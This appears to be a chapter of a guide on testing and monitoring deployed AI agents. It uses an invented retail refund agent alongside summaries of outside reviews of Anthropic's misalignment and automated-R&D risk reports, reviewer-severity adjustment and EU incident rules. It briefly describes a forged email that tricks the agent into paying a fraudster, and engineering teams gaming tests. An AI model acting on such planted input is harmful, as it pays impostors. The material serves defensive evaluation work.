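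Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how access and publication rights affect what an outside review can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers, from METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change its conclusions.

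Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their reason for agreeing may not hold for the next model if it is more capable. Readers would have missed this weakness if Anthropic had published only the verdict.

METR had much more access for two publications in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it used a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

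Greater access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but readers had to take more of that judgement on trust because they could not check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

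A review should also say which version of a report it covers. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update.

The most useful outside check for the refund agent is to regrade the evidence for the critical gate. Suppose the retailer's grader missed three violations in the 300 runs. A reviewer who regraded a random 60 would have about an even chance of seeing at least one of them. Regrading all 300 at three minutes each would take 15 hours, which is little time for a decision about payments of up to $2 million a week.

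### Do thresholds improve decisions?

The main argument for thresholds is that they make it harder to excuse a result that falls short. The refund agent missed its quality gate by 0.2 points, and a manager with a launch date could easily call that close enough. If the next agent missed by 0.5 points, the manager could cite the first as a precedent. Thresholds also give engineers a target and let outsiders check whether the organisation followed its own rules.

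Critics can object that the cutoff is more precise than the evidence justifies. If the agent had handled one more of its 400 requests correctly, the lower bound would have been −4.9 points and it would have passed. One request is almost no evidence of whether an agent is fit for release. Having several levels of autonomy reduces this problem, because an agent that narrowly fails can still enter a pilot.

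Thresholds also give teams a reason to game the tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. A team might leave out difficult cases or tune the agent to the known ones, so the retailer keeps some cases hidden.

Teams can also weaken a gate without meaning to. Suppose the retailer compares each update only with the previous version and allows a loss of up to five points. If each of five updates really loses two points, all five could pass, and the success rate would fall from 93% to 83%. The retailer can prevent this by also comparing every update with a fixed reference, such as the original staff baseline.

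Passing a test can also create false confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that organisations could use good reliability scores, which are necessary but not sufficient, to justify releasing an agent too early.

The dispute over Anthropic's early warning threshold supports both sides. Such a threshold should trigger before the danger is serious, so METR could reasonably consider the risk low and still suspect that the models had crossed it. But the threshold gives no warning if the developer and the reviewer disagree about whether a model has reached it. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of them, including the one for automated AI research. An update may correct a badly set threshold or make it easier to pass, and outsiders can't tell which unless the developer publishes both versions and its reasons for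 the change.

These objections are good reasons to limit the role of thresholds in release decisions. The retailer's managers should be free to stop an agent that has passed every gate if something in the traces worries them, but a failed critical gate should block release even if everything else about the agent looks good.

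## Monitoring, retesting and acting after release

The retailer's approval for its pilot expires as soon as anyone changes the model, prompts, refund policy or tools. But the refund agent can get worse without any of these changes, so the retailer also has to keep checking its live work. Suppose the agent has passed the pilot and now handles all 10,000 requests a week alone. As before, every figure for the retailer is invented.

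### What can change

Drift can come from the agent, its surroundings, or the people and programs that grade it.

| Source | Example | How the retailer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the model behind an unchanged name | Rerun the same test cases every week |
| Prompts | An engineer shortens the refund instructions to save money | Log the prompt version with every trace |
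| Tools | The order lookup returns yesterday's data when it is busy | Log response times and the age of the data |
| Data | A supplier's faulty kettles bring in an unfamiliar kind of claim | Compare the mix of requests from week to week |
| Users | Fraudsters share a trick that works on the agent | Review high-risk cases and fraud reports |
| Graders | A stricter reviewer joins the team | Have both reviewers grade some of the same traces |

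An agent that remembers earlier conversations can also change without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that old test results gradually stop describing such an agent because it changes from week to week. They recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. They write about military systems, but a refund agent that saves notes about customers has the same problem.

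Some faults are hard to notice because every step looks correct. Pandey describes a system that matched a client to a similar but incorrect record. Each later step used the wrong profile and passed its own checks, and the fault went unnoticed for several days. The refund agent could make this mistake if the retailer merged two customer databases and left duplicate accounts.

### From live requests to a finding

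Few organisations have an established method for this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) draws on practitioners' views from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The report lists problems without giving instructions or measuring how common each problem is. Several of these problems directly affect the retailer's routine.

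**Logging.** Workshop participants had trouble keeping logs across systems that run in different places. The retailer may store chats, identity checks and payments in separate systems. Unless all three use the same request number and synchronised clocks, a reviewer cannot tell whether the identity check came before the payment. Each live trace should also record the same version details as a stored test run.

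Each week, the retailer draws 200 requests at random and another 100 that look risky, for example because the customer has a new account or keeps trying after a refusal. The retailer uses the random sample to estimate the overall failure rate, but that sample contains only about two high-harm requests, so the retailer needs the risky sample to find serious faults. As with the stratified test sample, the retailer should not simply pool the two, because the risky cases would make the agent look worse than it is.

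**Grading.** A program checks every payment, a validated model judge grades the sampled messages, and people check some of its grades. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for live cases often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Customer surveys are a poor substitute because most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

The retailer compares each stratum with its baseline, using the same definition of success for both. It needs to decide in advance how large a difference requires action. Workshop participants called these limits "deviation thresholds" and said that monitoring needs them.

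If the success rate falls, the retailer should first check the grader by regrading some of last month's traces, then check whether the mix of requests has changed. Finally, it can rerun the baseline suite. If that score has also fallen, the model, prompts or scaffold has probably changed. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the live tools, data or customers.

### A stricter reviewer and a better agent

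A change of reviewer can hide a real improvement in an agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied Zara, an agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment company micro1. The company's records imply roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart.

The reviewers used a checklist covering nine areas, including conversation structure, delays and audio quality. The study averages the nine scores into an overall index and reports it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between interviews. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the picture.

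Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, and a third reviewer scored part of one batch. In the batches A and B shared, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

The raw average was almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. The index, which Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers and smoothed to remove some of the noise between batches, rose by 0.53 standard deviations from late March to 10 August. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's improvement raised the average by 0.48, but the change of reviewers lowered it by 0.34, so a manager who saw only the raw scores would have missed most of the improvement.

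The adjusted critical-failure rate started at 2.8%, peaked at 6.3% around 9 May and fell to 2.5% by 10 August. After an update on 12 April, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, while the critical-failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. The agent may have improved in most respects while its worst failures became more common. But a recording fault may explain part of the rise in critical failures, because candidates who reconnected could start a second recording that overwrote the first.

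### Separating the agent from the reviewer

The study's measurement equation is

score = state + reviewer severity + noise

The state is the agent's reliability at the time. Reviewer severity is how far a reviewer's scores tend to be above or below a reference reviewer's, and it is negative for a stricter reviewer. Noise covers scoring mistakes and differences in difficulty between interviews.

The average gap between two reviewers' scores on the same batch shows how much they differ in severity, because both are scoring the agent in the same state. A reviewer's severity should stay the same from one batch to another, so a change in that reviewer's scores shows how the agent has changed. The method therefore needs reviewers whose work overlaps.

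Suppose reviewer A gives the refund agent's messages an average of 80 out of 100 in March. In April the messages improve by four points, but reviewer B, who marks eight points lower than A, grades half of them. Ignoring noise, the April average is 80 + 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 80, so the retailer would see no change even though the agent had improved.

The retailer should estimate each reviewer's severity separately for each item it grades, rather than apply a single correction per reviewer. B scored delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. The two agreed closely on events such as frozen video but disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B was more lenient on critical failures, flagging 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%.

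Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on every batch. They treat a new version of a model judge as a new reviewer.

A checklist can also miss a problem that reviewers notice. On a test channel used before release, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist index barely changed. Almost all these scores came from one reviewer, so they show a change in that reviewer's opinion rather than a measured fault. Even so, asking reviewers for an overall judgement alongside the checklist takes little extra effort.

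### What the adjustment assumes

The adjustment depends on three main assumptions, and the study could test them only in part:

- **Similar interviews.** Each batch should contain a comparable mix of interviews. But software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for April postings to 44% for August ones. The recordings did not identify the job or the candidate, so the researchers could not correct for this.
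- **Stable standards.** Reviewers should interpret the checklist in the same way throughout. If both became more lenient together, the agent would appear to improve.
- **Constant severity.** The gap between A and B should stay the same. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, which is more variation than chance would explain, but B was stricter every time and the gap showed no trend.

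The method also requires that neither reviewer received harder interviews than the other within a batch. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment for reviewers, rose by 0.12 standard deviations a month, so the correction for B probably did not create the improvement, although A's standards could have changed.

Support tickets provide a check that does not depend on the reviewers. From May to September, the ratio of interview-related tickets to technical-issue tickets fell by about 10% a month, and the ratio of interview-related tickets to interviews fell by about 7% a month. The number of interview-related tickets did not fall, but technical-issue tickets and interviews grew faster. Only some candidates complain, so the tickets are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

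### Why the study cannot credit the evaluation

Zhang and Esposito do not claim that evaluation caused the improvement. The company evaluated the agent throughout the period, so there was no comparable agent without evaluation. It also did not deliberately vary how much evaluation it did. Its engineers might have made the same repairs without evaluation.

The timing of the repairs does not show whether evaluation findings prompted them. Of 27 groups of code changes, 63% came within seven days of the date by which reviewers had finished half of a batch, compared with 67% expected by chance. But the test was weak, detecting the connection in only 37% of simulations where every change followed a finding within about three weeks. The change log never cites an evaluation finding as the reason for a change.

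The company received new findings about every two weeks but updated the live agent only three times in five months. More findings might not have reduced failures if engineers lacked time to act on them.

The reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month. Assuming each avoided support ticket saves $100, the programme would cover this cost if it caused about 18% of the estimated reduction in September's tickets. That estimate compares September's tickets with the number expected if the ratio from the first four weeks of ticket data had continued. It does not show that evaluation caused any of the reduction.

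To measure the effect, a company would need to record which finding led to each repair and deliberately vary how much evaluation it does over time. The retailer can start by adding a field to its change log for the finding that led to each repair.

### How long a result remains useful

Much of the index's movement happened between logged updates. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the last logged update to the live agent. An unlogged change, a provider's update or a different mix of candidates could explain it.

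Without new evaluations, uncertainty about the agent's current state grows:

uncertainty variance after *h* weeks = variance at the last batch + *qh*

Here *q* is the drift rate, the variance that unlogged changes add each week. After about five weeks, the uncertainty reaches 0.20 standard deviations, as large as the change in the index around the April update, so the company could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened.

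The 95% range for this estimate is 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate the drift rate precisely. The index also moved in a few steps rather than gradually. When the researchers accounted for the late-May jump separately, they found no clear drift between the remaining updates. Five weeks is therefore a rough estimate of how long test results stay valid for one agent, not a general rule.

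The drift rate also helps determine how often to test. Frequent batches cost more, while long gaps leave decisions based on old information. Leaving out a part that barely depends on the interval, the average weekly cost is

*c*/*h* + *kqh*/2

where *c* is the cost of a batch, *h* the number of weeks between batches, and *k* the loss weight, which converts squared errors in the estimate into a weekly cost. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

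*h* = √(2*c* / (*kq*))

Suppose people review 300 random refund requests at $3 each, so *c* is $900. The agent's success rate drifts with a standard deviation of one percentage point a week, so *q* is 1. Acting on an estimate that is two points off costs the retailer $200 a week, so *k* is $200/2², or $50. The interval is √(1,800/50), or six weeks.

This formula is most accurate when sampling error is small compared with the drift between batches. At a 95% success rate, the study's full formula, which includes sampling error, gives 5.8 weeks, so the approximation is good enough here. Uncertainty about the drift rate matters far more, because if the retailer knew the rate as imprecisely as the study did, the interval could be anywhere from about three to thirteen weeks.

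The formula also assumes that drift is gradual, that losses grow with the square of the error, and that a repair can follow every finding, with no limit on the number of repairs. It is unsuitable for payments to impostors, because even one such payment calls for action.

### Scheduled, change-triggered and continuous testing

Testing can follow the calendar, respond to a change or run all the time.

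| Approach | Best use for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Finding drift that nobody logged | A fault can last until the next test |
| Change-triggered | Checking a new model, prompt, tool or policy | It misses changes the retailer does not know about |
| Continuous | Checking every payment and watching for sudden changes | It produces false alarms and may have no correct answers to check against |

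Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

Running a full suite after every change can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, which is 5,000 runs for 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent on a leading model, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. With refund runs at $0.20 each, it would cost $1,000.

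The retailer can combine the three approaches by having a program check every payment as it happens, engineers run the baseline suite after each change, and people review a random batch of live requests every six weeks. Running a small, fixed set of cases every week can reveal an unannounced change to the model sooner.

### Alarms and false alarms

A common way to monitor an agent is to define a normal range and raise an alarm when a result falls outside it. If the refund agent normally fails 5% of requests, a random sample of 200 will contain ten failures on average. The table shows how the threshold affects the alarms.

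| Failures needed for an alarm | False alarms if the rate stays at 5% | Chance of an alarm in the first week if the rate rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.4% of weeks, or about one every ten months | 79% |
| 20 | 0.3% of weeks, or about one every seven years | 53% |

The lower threshold catches more real declines but gives more false alarms. As with test metrics, false alarms also become more common as the retailer monitors more measures, and staff who see too many may start to ignore them. For ordinary errors, the team can check an alarm with a new random sample before it restricts the agent.

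A weekly threshold often misses slow declines. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of failures above the expected number, so several slightly bad weeks can raise an alarm even if no single week would. The team still has to choose a threshold for that total and estimate how often it would raise a false alarm.

The normal range can also change without any fault in the agent. For example, claims may double after Christmas. The retailer should compare January with earlier Januaries, if it has the records, and look at each type of request separately.

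The retailer can detect some problems without knowing the correct decision on each claim. It can track the share of claims the agent refuses, the average payment, the number of steps the agent takes, and how often customers ask for a person. Pandey recommends comparing such measures with the condition of the tools. In one of his examples, a system under heavy load skipped part of its data collection to stay fast. Its speed and error rates looked normal while its decisions got worse. Comparing refusal rates during busy and quiet hours would give the refund team a better chance of finding this fault.

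### When to reset a baseline

The retailer needs a new baseline when the old one no longer measures the same job. A new refund policy may change the correct result in many cases, and a new grader may apply a different standard. The retailer may also raise the baseline after a lasting improvement, so that it will notice if the agent falls back to its old level.

The retailer should not reset the baseline just because performance has fallen and stayed low. Suppose the success rate falls by half a percentage point a month and the retailer replaces the baseline with the latest result each time. With 800 live requests in each month's sample, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two months is about two points, so each monthly fall is too small to distinguish from noise. After a year, the success rate has dropped from 95% to 89%, and weekly failures have risen from 500 to 1,100.

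Teams should keep the original baseline and compare each month's results with it too, as they should for a series of small losses from updates. For each reset, they should record the old and new values, the reason and who approved it.

When the grader changes, the old and new graders should be compared on the same stored runs. Suppose the old grader passes 95% of 500 stored runs and the new one passes 92%. The three-point gap comes from the graders, because the runs have not changed. If the new grader then passes 89% of current runs, the retailer should compare that figure with 92%, not 95%.

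### Choosing what to do

A finding is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The retailer can write its response plan before release.

| Finding | Action | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Results stay in the normal range, or an alarm proves false | Continue | Record the result and the cause of any alarm |
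| The agent gets worse at rare requests only | Restrict: send rare requests to staff | Repair the agent and test it on new rare cases |
| New faults appear after an update | Roll back to the previous version | Repair the update and put it through the release gate again |
| The agent pays an unverified person or reveals personal data | Suspend the action concerned, or the whole agent if the cause is unclear | Find the cause, check for other victims and retest |
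| Live results meet the gate for more autonomy | Widen autonomy by one step | Test the new kind of work and watch it closely |

A rollback rule should specify the trigger, the deadline and the person who can order it. For example, the engineer on duty could roll back any update that fails at least 30 of its first 400 randomly chosen requests. The old version would fail about 20. This rule would lead to a rollback for about 2% of updates that don't change the failure rate and about 96% of updates that double it. Grading has to be fast because the agent handles 400 requests in about seven hours.

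The old version may no longer work if the provider has withdrawn the model or the payment tool has stopped accepting the old request format. The retailer should practise a rollback before release and run the baseline suite on the restored version. Rolling back will not help if the same fraud works on both versions, and it cannot recover money already paid out.

Suspending the agent also takes preparation. Staff would need 500 hours a week to handle its requests at three minutes each. A retailer that has moved its refund staff to other jobs may feel forced to keep a dangerous agent running. It should keep enough trained people to cover urgent claims and decide which requests can wait.

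The retailer needs new evidence before giving the agent more autonomy. A good record on payments of up to $200 is weak evidence about payments of $500, because larger payments attract different fraudsters. After a suspension, the retailer should restore the agent's permissions in steps, as it did at release.

### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose a fraudster sends the refund agent a forged email that appears to confirm the customer's identity, and the agent pays. The team first stops similar payments and saves the trace, the tool responses and the exact version of every component. It then searches past traces for similar messages, because earlier cases may have gone unnoticed.

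Next, the team recreates the case with fictional customer details and confirms that the faulty version still fails. If the test never reproduces the failure, passing it does not show that a repair worked. The team should write several versions of the forged email and add cases in which genuine customers forward real emails, so that an agent cannot pass by rejecting every email.

One successful run is not enough to show that a repair worked if the fault occurs only sometimes. An agent that pays the fraudster in one run out of five has a 33% chance of passing five independent runs in a row without any repair, and about a 4% chance of passing 14. Making the payment tool reject emails as proof of identity might be a stronger repair, and the team can test it directly.

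The team then adds the case to the regression suite, keeps a few variations hidden from the engineers, and leaves the case and its variations out of its estimate of the overall success rate. It should also check whether the incident involved a type of request missing from the original specification. If so, the team needs more than one new test.

### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act also sets monitoring and incident duties for high-risk systems. These duties probably would not cover the refund agent, but they could cover an interviewing agent like Zara if a company used it in the EU, because the Act treats employment as a high-risk use.

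Under the text published by the European Commission, deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

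The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. They need a written monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for it.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

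Most of these duties have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply. The monitoring and reporting articles are in a different chapter from those rules but depend on the same high-risk classification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance.

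The incident rules also prohibit a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A quick repair could destroy evidence, so a provider should suspend the system and preserve an exact copy before its engineers change anything. The refund team can do the same, even though the law does not appear to require it.
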